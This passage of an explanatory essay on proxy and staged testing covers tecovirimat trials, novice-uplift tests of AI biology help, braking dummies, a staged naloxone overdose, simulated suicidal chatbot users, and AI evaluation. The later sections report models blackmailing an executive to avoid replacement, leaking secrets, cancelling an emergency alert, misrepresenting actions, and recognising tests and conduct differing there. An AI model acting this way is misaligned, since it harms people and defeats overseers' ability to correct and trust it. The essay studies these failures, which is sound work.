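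**Mild disease.** Tecovirimat might prevent deaths without making lesions heal faster, but the trials had too few deaths to show this. STOMP was especially unlikely to detect such a benefit because its randomised patients had a median of nine lesions, and everyone with severe mpox or a high risk of it received the drug, which left no comparison group for them. This limitation applies less to PALM007, where most patients had severe disease by lesion count. In those patients the healing rate was 1.20 times as high with tecovirimat, but the interval (0.98 to 1.48) was also consistent with no difference.

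Some evidence suggests that healing time was a poor measure. Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026), in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, infected 32 monkeys with a clade II virus that is rarely fatal. Early treatment greatly reduced the number of lesions, but the lesions that appeared took as long to heal as those in untreated animals. A drug could therefore work quite well and still fail on healing time, the main outcome of all four trials. But such a drug should also reduce the amount of virus, and the human trials found no clear sign of a reduction.

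**Late treatment.** Rössler and colleagues started treating eight monkeys on day 2, eight on day 5 and eight on day 9, and left eight untreated. Only two of the day-2 group developed lesions that progressed. Treatment from day 5, around when lesions first appeared, reduced the burden of progressing lesions about 35-fold and the burden of all lesions about 3.6-fold. Treatment from day 9 had no clear effect. People in the trials had typically been ill for six to nine days, so they were probably at least as far into the disease as the day-9 monkeys. SIGA, which makes tecovirimat, funded this study and helped design and analyse it. The staff who counted lesions also knew which animals had been treated. But the earlier studies had also found that treatment from day 6 worked less well, so SIGA did not invent the late-treatment explanation after the trials failed.

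The human evidence that late treatment caused the failure is weak. PALM007 patients who began treatment within four days of their first symptoms healed 1.30 times as fast as those on placebo (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.73), compared with 1.03 times for those who began after a week. SIGA chose these groups after seeing the data. In STOMP, a quarter of the patients began within five days, and among them those on placebo did slightly better. Both trials relied on patients to remember when they first felt ill. EMA considers late treatment a plausible but not established reason for the failure.

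If late treatment is the reason, tecovirimat would help only those smallpox patients who get it early. The first victims of an attack might be treated too late, because doctors would not be expecting smallpox. People exposed later would have a better chance of early treatment, since people would be watching for symptoms.

EMA's *Scientific conclusions* treat the mpox results as not directly relevant to smallpox, because the two viruses multiply at different times and cause different diseases. SIGA argues, for instance, that the amount of virus in the blood has often peaked by the time the rash appears in mpox, but not in smallpox. EMA agrees that the peak comes early in mpox, though most of the measurements began after the rash appeared.

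Zucker draws the opposite conclusion. He told CUIMC News that success against mpox would have made researchers fairly confident about smallpox because the viruses are so similar. After the failure, he said, "we have no reason to think it would work for smallpox".

That goes too far, since the monkey studies and the laboratory results are still evidence. But EMA's position is also awkward, because the approval depended on monkeypox in monkeys being informative about smallpox in people. It is hard to see why we should then learn almost nothing about smallpox from monkeypox in people. The best defence is that the monkeys' disease was more like smallpox, because the monkeys were dying and most of the patients were not.

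How far confidence should fall depends on how surprising the failure was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health agency was 80 percent sure before the trials that prompt treatment works against smallpox, and that the trials had a 95 percent chance of failing if it doesn't. If the agency thinks the trials had a 60 percent chance of failing even if prompt treatment works, because patients started late, its confidence should drop only to about 72 percent. If it thinks that chance was only 20 percent, its confidence should drop to about 46 percent.

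Even 46 percent could justify giving a fairly safe drug to someone with a disease that kills a third of the people who get it, but it would be a poor reason to stockpile less vaccine.

### What regulators decided

EMA's committee for human medicines recommended in March 2026 that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox. The European Commission made this binding on 29 May, according to EMA's *Tecovirimat SIGA*. The drug remains authorised for smallpox, cowpox and complications of smallpox vaccination. EMA reasoned that trials in these conditions remain impossible, few or no other treatments exist, and the animal data "should be predictive" where no human results contradict them. It also wanted the product information to state plainly that there are no human data on whether the drug works in these conditions.

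The FDA had approved tecovirimat only for smallpox, so it had no mpox approval to withdraw.

PALM007 supported one part of the original argument. Drug levels in patients' blood were similar to those in healthy volunteers, as the FDA had assumed, so the dose was probably not the problem, at least in mpox.

### Testing AI models for weapons knowledge

An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI model could help a novice make a biological weapon cannot ask volunteers to try. The usual substitutes are written questions and laboratory work with harmless materials. Both measure how much help a model can provide. They do not measure whether it would comply with a request for that help, which depends on its training and safeguards.

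*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment failed. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer by searching the web, and an answer is marked correct only if it identifies every correct statement in a list. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent and outperformed 94 percent of the experts.

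Later models have scored even higher. xAI's model card for Grok 4, published in August 2025, reports about 60 percent. But a person who gets excellent advice can still contaminate the sample.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good answers lead to good laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted five tasks, including growing cells, that together modelled a way of producing viruses in a laboratory. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to AI models, while the other 76 had only the internet.

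| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close (*p* = 0.059). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and tended to get further through each one. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

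Only nine people completed the workflow, so the trial could have missed a large effect. A rough interval for the AI group's completion rate runs from about a fifth of the other group's rate to nearly three times that rate. If AI truly doubled the rate, a trial this size would have less than a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. "No significant uplift" accurately describes the main result, but it does not mean that AI made no difference.

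Results on written tasks are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts also tried. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so more practised users might get better results from the same models.

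### Which way a substitute points

Someone who cannot complete an easier substitute for a task probably cannot complete the real task, and someone who can complete a harder substitute probably can. Completing the easier substitute or failing the harder one is much weaker evidence about the real task.

| | Substitute easier than the real task | Substitute harder than the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Evidence of inability | Little evidence |
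| Passes | Little evidence | Evidence of ability |

If succeeding at the real task requires everything that the substitute requires and more, the chance of success at the real task cannot be higher than at the substitute. An upper bound measured on the substitute therefore also applies to the real task, but only if the substitute is easier in every way that matters and the people or model being tested are trying to succeed.

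How much a test result shows depends on the claim it is used to support. The virology questions are easier than making a weapon because they involve no laboratory work, so o3's score is little evidence that it could get a novice through the whole process. But the questions are about as hard as most real requests for help with laboratory problems, and possibly harder, so the score is good evidence for the narrower claim that o3 can advise on such problems as well as a specialist. A low score would have been weak evidence that a model was harmless, since most of the experts also did badly. The computer-based problems that Zhang and colleagues used are also easier than physical work, so the novices' success at them shows little about what they could do in a laboratory.

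The novice trial comes closer to evidence of inability. Its tasks were safer and simpler than making a weapon, and the laboratory was already equipped, yet about 95 percent of the AI group failed to complete them. The 95 percent upper bound on that group's completion rate is about 12 percent. But the trial was harder than a real attempt in other ways. The volunteers had one summer, whereas someone determined to cause harm could take years, get training or recruit a biologist. The bound therefore applies only to similar novices with similar time and models. Even a completion rate of 5 percent would not be reassuring if many people tried.

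How much the failed mpox trials count against tecovirimat as a smallpox treatment depends on whether they were an easier or a harder test than smallpox would be. The failure is strong evidence against the drug if mpox was an easier test because it is milder, but weak evidence if the trials were a harder test because treatment began so late. Anyone who defends the drug by pointing out that mpox is mild has to claim that mildness made a benefit harder to detect, even if it also made patients easier to treat. Since early treatment was an easier test, the monkeys' survival is good evidence only for treatment that starts as early as theirs did.

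### Why a claim of inability expires

A tecovirimat capsule made today does the same thing as one made in 2018. Viruses can become resistant to it, but EMA puts resistance at under 1 percent of mpox samples so far. AI models change much faster and usually become more capable, so one model's failure on an easy task doesn't show that its successor will also fail. Evidence of ability lasts longer, because later models from the same developer seldom lose a skill entirely.

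The novice trial tested models from mid-2025, so its results do not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which are more than a year newer. Repeating the trial for each new model would be difficult, since the laboratory work alone took a summer and the results came out the following year. Written tests are much quicker to repeat, but a high score does not establish what a novice could do in a laboratory. A safety claim can also become outdated without any change to the model, if users learn to ask better questions or somebody connects the model to better tools.

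Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. For every earlier model, it had been able to rule out a level of weapons-related ability that would require stronger protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could no longer clearly do so. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, but it released the model with the stronger protections, which include measures meant to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

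## Staged emergencies and constructed tests of harmful AI behaviour

Unlike a proxy, a staged test uses the real system, or the real people who will use it, but makes the situation harmless. For example, a real car brakes for a foam child, or a teenager sprays water up a manikin's nose. Testers can then watch the behaviour they care about without waiting for a rare event. The linking assumption is that whatever they removed to make the scene safe does not affect the behaviour. This assumption is more plausible for a car's brakes than for a person, who knows that the manikin cannot die, or for an AI model, which may identify the scene as a likely test.

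### Soft targets on a test track

In a typical test of automatic braking, a child-sized dummy comes out from behind parked cars and crosses in front of the test car. A belt or a low platform moves the dummy, which is soft enough that a collision does little damage. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, runs a test like this, and others with adult and cyclist dummies. The international standard ISO 19206 specifies how such dummies should appear to cameras and radar. For example, the pedestrian's legs swing because radar can detect the movement.

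A track test includes physical details that a simulator may get wrong, such as glare on the camera, tyre grip and the delay before the brakes engage. Testers can also repeat a run with one thing changed, such as the light.

The result depends heavily on the timing the testers choose. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 mph and the dummy appears 2 metres to the side of the centre of the car's path, moving at 3 mph on course for a collision. The car is then about 17 metres away. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it has about 0.7 seconds to detect the dummy and start braking in time to stop. If the dummy runs at 6 mph instead, the car is only about 8 metres away when the dummy appears, and it cannot stop short of the dummy's path even if it brakes at once. Twenty passes at the slower speed would put an upper bound of 14 percent on the car's chance of failing that exact test, but would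 provide almost no evidence about the faster speed.

The dummy also moves in a straight line, whereas a child may hesitate or turn back, and the track has none of the clutter of a street. In most braking tests the testers set the car's speed, so the results don't show whether a driverless car would have slowed down near a school, which was the open question in the Santa Monica collision.

Still, the linking assumption is fairly strong here, because engineers can check much of it safely. They can record real children walking at a safe distance from a parked car and compare the sensor data with data from the dummy.

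### A simulated overdose

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose, but somebody else usually has to give it because the patient is unconscious. In the United States, a naloxone nasal spray had been available by prescription since 2015, and the FDA approved it for over-the-counter sale on 29 March 2023, according to CenCal Health's *FDA Approves First Over-the-Counter Naloxone Nasal Spray* (2023). Doctors already knew the drug worked, but it was unclear whether an untrained person could use it correctly by following the package instructions.

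Emergent BioSolutions could not arrange real overdoses to see what bystanders would do, so it staged one. The company's *Rx-to-OTC Switch for NARCAN® (naloxone HCl) Nasal Spray 4 mg* (2023) describes a room set up as though the participant had walked in and found a family member, represented by a manikin, unresponsive in bed. A film played as a distraction, and a carton held two sprays filled with water. The interviewer asked participants to show how they would use the product to save their relative.

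The study had 71 participants at sites in four regions of the country. They were 18 adults from the general public, 19 adolescents aged 15 to 17, 16 adults who had recently used opioids, and 18 friends, relatives or carers of people who take opioids. Three-quarters had never heard of naloxone, and about 30 percent had low literacy.

| Task | Success rate | 95% interval | Target for the bottom of the interval |
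|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the spray with a thumb on the plunger | 97.2% | 90.3–99.2% | 85% |
| Put the tip of the nozzle in a nostril | 97.2% | 90.3–99.2% | 90% |
| Press the plunger firmly | 94.4% | 86.4–97.8% | 90% |
| Call 911 immediately after the first dose | 91.5% | 82.8–96.1% | None |

Pressing the plunger narrowly missed its target. The median time to the first dose was 67 seconds, and the slowest participant took 164.

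Reviewers at the FDA (2023) thought the test was easier than a real overdose. The interviewer told participants to use the package directions and invited them to describe what they were doing, and three people described the tasks without performing them. The reviewers also objected that participants could study the label for as long as they liked before the emergency began. Emergent BioSolutions says instead that nobody saw the label before entering the room and that the 67 seconds include the time spent reading it. The disagreement matters because a bystander who has never opened the carton is probably the most likely to fail.

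The company, Emergent, set pass marks for the study and reported percentages, whereas the FDA regards such studies mainly as a way to find out why people make mistakes, and asked for a description of each one. Five participants had made an error in giving the first dose. The errors were caused partly by the carton, which had steps 1 and 2 on its side and steps 3 to 5 on its back. Some people turned to the back, began at step 3 ("Call 911") and skipped the instructions for giving the drug. One person held the spray upside down.

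An interview could easily have missed these problems. In an earlier FDA study, 710 people talked through a model label, and 98.2 percent correctly included giving the first dose.

Emergent then changed the carton. At a public meeting in February 2023, the company presented a version with all the steps on one panel, which it had not tested in a staged overdose, according to HBW Insight's *Green Light For First OTC Naloxone In US*. The success rates in the table are therefore for a carton that never went on sale. The new design is probably better because it removes a known cause of errors, but nobody had measured how much better it was when the FDA approved it.

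Staging also revealed mistakes that ordinary records would miss. For the prescription spray, Emergent BioSolutions had received reports of 0.28 medication errors per 100,000 doses distributed. In the staged overdose, about 7 percent of people, or 7,000 per 100,000, made an error with the first dose. That rate is about 25,000 times the reported one. The two rates measure different things, and many of the distributed doses were probably never used, but the size of the gap suggests that people rarely report mistakes with a spray during an overdose.

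### Chatbots and suicidal users

Conversations between chatbots and suicidal people are hazardous and common. OpenAI has estimated that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week indicate a suicide plan or intent. Developers can study those conversations afterwards, but they cannot ethically recruit suicidal people to test whether an unreleased chatbot would harm them.

Professionals can play the patients instead. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, 20 resident physicians and psychologists acted out depression, psychosis and an adjustment disorder. They gave ChatGPT more than 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, but rated its answers less appropriate in the psychosis scenario.

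In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) have an AI model play the patient because human role-play is expensive and raises ethical questions of its own. Their test, from the mental-health company Spring Health, gives the model an invented person's history, level of suicide risk and readiness to talk about it. The model then holds a conversation with the chatbot under test.

To check the scoring, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, generated 90 conversations between ten invented users and three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro). Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had taken part. They judged whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked directly about them, guided the person towards human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of what an AI should do.

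Of the clinicians' ratings, 31 percent were best practice, 34 percent were suboptimal with little potential for harm, and 24 percent were high potential for harm. The rest were for cases with no risk to respond to. An AI judge using the same questions rated the chatbot as potentially harmful in half of the conversations because it did not establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

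Experts don't always agree about what a safe reply is. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that in an early round, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating only 36 to 48 percent of the time, depending on the question. The developers then split the scoring into narrow, mostly yes-or-no questions, and agreement rose to about 75 percent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the clinicians' agreement with each other was then 0.77, and the AI judge's agreement with the majority of clinicians was 0.81.

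Some of the disagreements behind these figures were serious. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because a single answer could move a rating from one end of the scale to the other. The AI judges each missed between 15 and 23 percent of the cases that most clinicians rated highly harmful. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, so outsiders might agree with them less.

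### Do simulated patients match real ones?

The clinicians in that study also rated the simulated users' realism from 1 to 5. The users averaged 3.4 for how they presented their problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. Bentley and colleagues had designed some users to hide their suicidal thoughts and others to speak openly, but the clinicians' impression matched the design in only 36.5 percent of ratings, about as often as guessing among the three levels of openness would. This is a serious weakness, because people who reveal little are the hardest to help and a good test needs enough of them. The developers have since expanded the test to 100 simulated users and tried to make them less repetitive.

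Simulated patients also resemble one another too much. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models' answers to psychiatric questionnaires with those of real people who had the same total score. The real respondents differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients did. On a standard depression questionnaire, real people with high scores answered "not at all" to 10 to 15 percent of the questions, because even a severely depressed person may sleep well or have a normal appetite. The models gave that answer at most 4.5 percent of the time.

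People are better at faking than models are. The same study used data from students told by researchers to pretend to be injured to get money. They denied symptoms 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same scores, while no model playing such a student did so more than 0.37 times as often. Giving a model a real person's pattern of symptoms to put into words restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation in interviews.

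Most of this evidence concerns questionnaires, so it may not fully apply to conversations about suicide. If it does, the tests could be too easy. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that chatbots assess risk adequately at the extremes but fail at intermediate levels. Models told to act mildly depressed gave answers that scored above the mild range, so a tester who wanted intermediate cases might get obvious ones. The test by Bentley and colleagues seems to have had the opposite problem, because when the clinicians disagreed with the intended level of risk, they nearly always judged it to be lower.

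*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared AI patients with human actors. The clinical content was similar, but the AI patients differed in style and expressed more negative emotion. Even an AI patient that matched an actor might not resemble a real patient.

Real conversations provide a partial check. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The researchers used the rule of three to put an upper bound of 0.5 percent on the failure rate per conversation.

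That bound applies to the product of exposure and conditional failure probability. For the conditional failure probability alone, six successes give an upper bound of 39 percent. A wider search through 20,000 conversations found three about self-harm in which Ash had given no crisis resources. Staged conversations supply far more relevant trials for the same amount of reading, since nearly all of them involve risk. But real users do things that test designers are unlikely to think of. One person in the audit had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger, and Ash's separate safety classifier did not trigger when the person later used only the code.

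### A test of blackmail

In the suicide tests, the danger is that a chatbot handles someone's crisis badly. Researchers also stage situations in which an AI agent could gain something by doing harm. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*.

The model under test managed a fictional company's email, and its instructions gave it a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails it read showed that a new executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with one that had different goals. Nobody suggested blackmail, but the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody who could overrule him was reachable in time.

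Anthropic ran this test on 16 models from several companies, 100 times each. It also tried a version with the threat of replacement but no conflict over goals. In a third version, the model faced no threat of replacement, but its goal conflicted with the company's direction, and it could leak confidential military designs to a rival that shared its goal. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and a goal conflict | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaking, with a goal conflict only |
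|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Many of the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then blackmailed anyway. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent. In a version with both a replacement threat and a goal conflict, an instruction not to disclose confidential information reduced leaking from 96 to 75 percent.

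In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Anthropic left out models that had also cancelled alerts when they had no motive to, since they may have misunderstood the situation. Of the ten remaining models, DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert in 94 percent of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65 percent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none.

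### Did the scenario force the outcome?

Anthropic repeatedly rewrote the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and removed the honest ways for a model to protect its goal. It also put the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails. Anthropic acknowledges that a model may use such a detail simply because it is there, much as an audience expects a gun shown in the first act of a play to go off later. On this view, the models were completing an obvious plot and would behave quite differently in an ordinary office.

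Anthropic replies that it restricted the options on purpose, because a model that could pursue its goal in twenty ways might misbehave in many different ways, which would make models hard to compare. Anthropic agrees that real deployments offer more alternatives and that the models preferred ethical ones when they had them.

The results themselves offer better answers to the objection. The models always had the harmless option of doing nothing and accepting replacement, and some usually took it. The control runs are a stronger answer, because they show that the affair was not enough by itself to produce blackmail. When the researchers removed the threat and the goal conflict but left the sensitive information in place, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked information, once. This does not fully answer the objection, since an affair together with a threat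 makes a much more obvious plot than an affair alone.

Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. The model blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it was only playing along with a story, since it might then be expected to misbehave more when it recognised the situation as fictional. However, what a model writes may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

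### What a 96 percent failure rate means

The blackmail rate is a conditional failure probability for one scenario, which the designers chose because it produced failures. Like failure rates from generated driving scenes, it doesn't measure how often the situation arises, so it cannot show how often Claude Opus 4 would blackmail somebody in real use. Anthropic thinks none of its exact scenarios is likely to occur.

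Even the conditional probability changes drastically with the details of the scenario, so a model has no fixed "blackmail rate". Removing the goal conflict lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 80 percent to zero. When Anthropic varied the goal it gave Claude Opus 4 in the leaking scenario, the rate ranged from 84 percent for a goal of protecting individual autonomy to 2 percent for a goal of putting ethics first.

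The naloxone results are a better guide than the blackmail study to how often the tested behaviour would occur in real situations. Finding a relative unresponsive in bed is an ordinary way to encounter an overdose, whereas the blackmail scenario was deliberately unusual.

Even one clear case in an unusual scenario shows that a model trained to refuse harmful requests can blackmail someone of its own accord, which a developer might have denied before the study. The high rates also show that the behaviour was not a rare accident of random sampling, and its appearance in models from different companies suggests that it did not come from one developer's mistake. Anthropic knew of no such conduct in real use when it published the study, but a year later, in the AISI incident, agents acted against real people.

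A test that finds no harmful behaviour is less informative. A model that never blackmails in 100 runs could still do so up to 3 percent of the time in that scenario, and more often in another. The test has also become less informative over time, because Anthropic published the code and later models may have learned about the scenario in training. If a model from late 2026 declined to blackmail the executive, it might have done so only because it recognised the scenario.

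### Petri

A tester can reduce this problem by generating new scenarios each time. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, does this with three AI models. An auditor model receives a short description of a situation and acts it out with the model under test over many turns, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools that model uses. A third model reads the whole conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deceiving the user, cooperating with misuse, or taking drastic action that nobody asked for.

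Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the second version, which came out in January with 181 starting descriptions, 70 of them new. In some of the new ones, several agents collude or a model receives private information that could clear somebody of wrongdoing. Anthropic ran every description with two auditors, giving 362 conversations for each tested model, and had three judges score each conversation. One auditor and one judge were Claude models, so Anthropic was partly using its own models to assess its own models, but the other auditor and the other two judges came from OpenAI and Google.

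Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, rarely deceiving users or helping with misuse. Earlier models much more often lied about what they had done or produced plans that could help terrorists. Grok 4 stood out for taking action nobody had requested and then misrepresenting it when questioned. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the descriptions invite each kind of misbehaviour.

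Models have not improved steadily since then. Claude Mythos 5, for example, often attacked outside targets in the simulated exercises that followed the AISI incident, although its successor almost never did.

Version 2.0 also tries to make the scenarios more realistic, so that models are less likely to notice that they are in a test. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of clue. Some are part of what the test is about, such as a model having unusual authority, and removing them would remove the temptation. Others are just poor staging, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a secret file in too convenient a place. Anthropic made two changes to reduce the second kind:

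- Another AI model checks each of the auditor's messages before the tested model sees it, and asks for a rewrite if the message seems unrealistic.
- The researchers rewrote the descriptions by hand, adding names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent. They also moved opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation and made them less obvious.

For Claude models, the rewritten descriptions alone reduced mentions of being tested by a median of 21.7 percent, the checker alone by 37.2 percent, and the two together by 47.3 percent, which left about half of the mentions. Anthropic expects that unspoken suspicion also fell, but has no firm evidence of how much.

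Most kinds of misbehaviour were about as common after the changes as before, but drastic action on the model's own initiative became less common in several models. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that some models had missed the opportunity for such action because it now appeared later and among routine material, so the drop is not clear evidence of restraint.

Suppose a model notices an obvious opportunity to misbehave in 90 of 100 runs and takes it in 9. In a more realistic version of the test, it notices the opportunity in only 40 of 100 runs and takes it in 6. Its failure rate per run has fallen from 9 to 6 percent, but its conditional failure probability, counting only the runs where it noticed the opportunity, has risen from 10 to 15 percent. To tell whether realism made the model behave better or worse, a tester therefore has to record how often the model noticed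 the opportunity as well as how often it took it.

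## Whether a harmless test can represent a dangerous deployment

Better staging can make a test of an AI agent harder to recognise, as it did with Petri, but a safe test always differs from a dangerous deployment because the agent can't do serious harm in it. Some AI safety researchers call this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift. It matters most for a model that would behave well whenever it might be in a test and do harm once it was sure it wasn't. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares the developer to King Lear, whose daughters flattered him until he had given them his kingdom.

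The argument runs as follows:

1. A test of a model that nobody yet trusts must limit the harm the model can do.
2. A useful deployment must let the model do things that have real consequences.
3. So tests and deployments always differ.
4. A capable model may detect the difference and act on it.
5. So good conduct in tests need not carry over to deployment.

### Raising the stakes gradually

A test doesn't have to be completely harmless. A developer can give a model access to a few things whose loss would be tolerable, then widen the access if nothing goes wrong. Each stage is a real deployment, so a model that believes it is deployed is correct. If misconduct grows steadily with the stakes, it will appear in the early stages, while the damage is still small.

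When the stakes are raised gradually, no early stage contains an opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and a model waiting for one would have a reason to avoid small lapses. This method therefore works well for catching careless models but poorly for patient ones, and it will probably become less useful as models get better at planning.

### Useful models with little power

A model can also be useful without much power. If an engineer reviews every change that a programming assistant makes, the assistant has few chances to do harm by itself. The developer can test it under the same restrictions, so its chances to do harm are nearly the same in the test as in deployment.

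This is a good reason to restrict models, but restricting them takes people's time because somebody has to do the reviewing. As users hand over more work to agents without checking it, this objection applies to fewer deployments.

### A difference the model cannot see

Two situations can give a model the same inputs even when its actions have different consequences. An agent that deletes a file may get the same confirmation whether the file was real or simulated.

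*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that models often cannot tell a test from real use. The researchers took recordings of AISI staff working with Claude Code, a programming agent, and had another AI model simulate sessions with similar tasks. They then showed Claude models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to be a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time.

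The models did much better when the simulated task included a chance to sabotage AI safety research, often citing the unusually high stakes. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, because the worst risks arise in work that models probably do not do yet. OpenAI's replayed conversations looked real to GPT-5.2 partly because they contained so few such opportunities. Souly and colleagues also note that suspicion of being tested would weaken a test less if real high-stakes work aroused it equally often, since the test would then still resemble the deployment.

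Tests of four models found no sabotage, and a later round by UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage either. These results are evidence that the models would not sabotage research carelessly, but weaker evidence that they would not do so when confident of not getting caught.

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot tell a test from real use. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can work out its own circumstances and get around oversight. The paper argues that a model that fails these tests is very unlikely to be capable of scheming successfully, and applies this argument to the Gemini models of the time. Like the claim that a model cannot help make a weapon, the argument stops holding once models become capable enough. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*,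 Chaudhary, Su and colleagues studied 15 open models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters and found that the internal distinction between tests and real use grows predictably with model size.

### Behaviour that does not depend on recognition

Many faults do not depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested. A model that invents references will usually do so in both tests and real use, so ordinary tests measure this kind of fault well. This can remain true as models improve, because developers can train for consistency. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. But a developer can check that consistency only in situations that are safe to create.

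Even proof that a model cannot recognise tests would not show that its behaviour in a harmless test will carry over to a dangerous deployment. The model may have learned to behave well in the situations it was trained on and still behave badly in an unfamiliar one, without planning to.

### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise tests. Researchers measure it by asking the model, searching its written reasoning, or examining its internal activity.

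Asking a model whether it was being tested and searching its reasoning for remarks about being tested can give opposite results. UK AISI asked two Claude models, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. The rate of unprompted remarks about being in a test fell from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6. A developer who only searched the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

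Training can quickly raise the rate of evaluation awareness. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reports that the rate in an experimental OpenAI model rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent between the early and late parts of one training run. The rate also rose in a separate, smaller run whose starting data contained no examples that mentioned being in a test, because the researchers had removed them.

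The figures also depend heavily on the test. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near American levels within a few months. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported that one of them, Kimi K2.6, scored 60 percent in tests by the Singapore laboratory Neo Research. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which used different tasks, found that Kimi K2.6's rate was below 5 percent whenever the relevant information came from a tool.

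Researchers usually examine a model's internal activity by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Given one random test prompt and one random real one, their chosen probe would correctly identify the test prompt about 82 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for prompt length alone. They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts from deception tests, and the share it classed as test-like ranged from 37 to 100 percent across the sets.

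*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar internal distinction in six open models, with a corresponding figure above 70 percent for each at its best layer. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and the probe was almost useless for predicting which replies would.

These probes may not detect awareness at all. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separated the format of a prompt from its purpose and found that probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of standard benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts. A probe that only recognises benchmark formatting would score well in most of these studies, but it would provide little evidence about how a model sees an opportunity to seize power.

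### Whether recognition changes conduct

A model might behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test. To find out, researchers have to vary whether the model recognises the test while keeping the scenario the same, because an obviously artificial scenario could both make the model suspicious and make it behave unusually.

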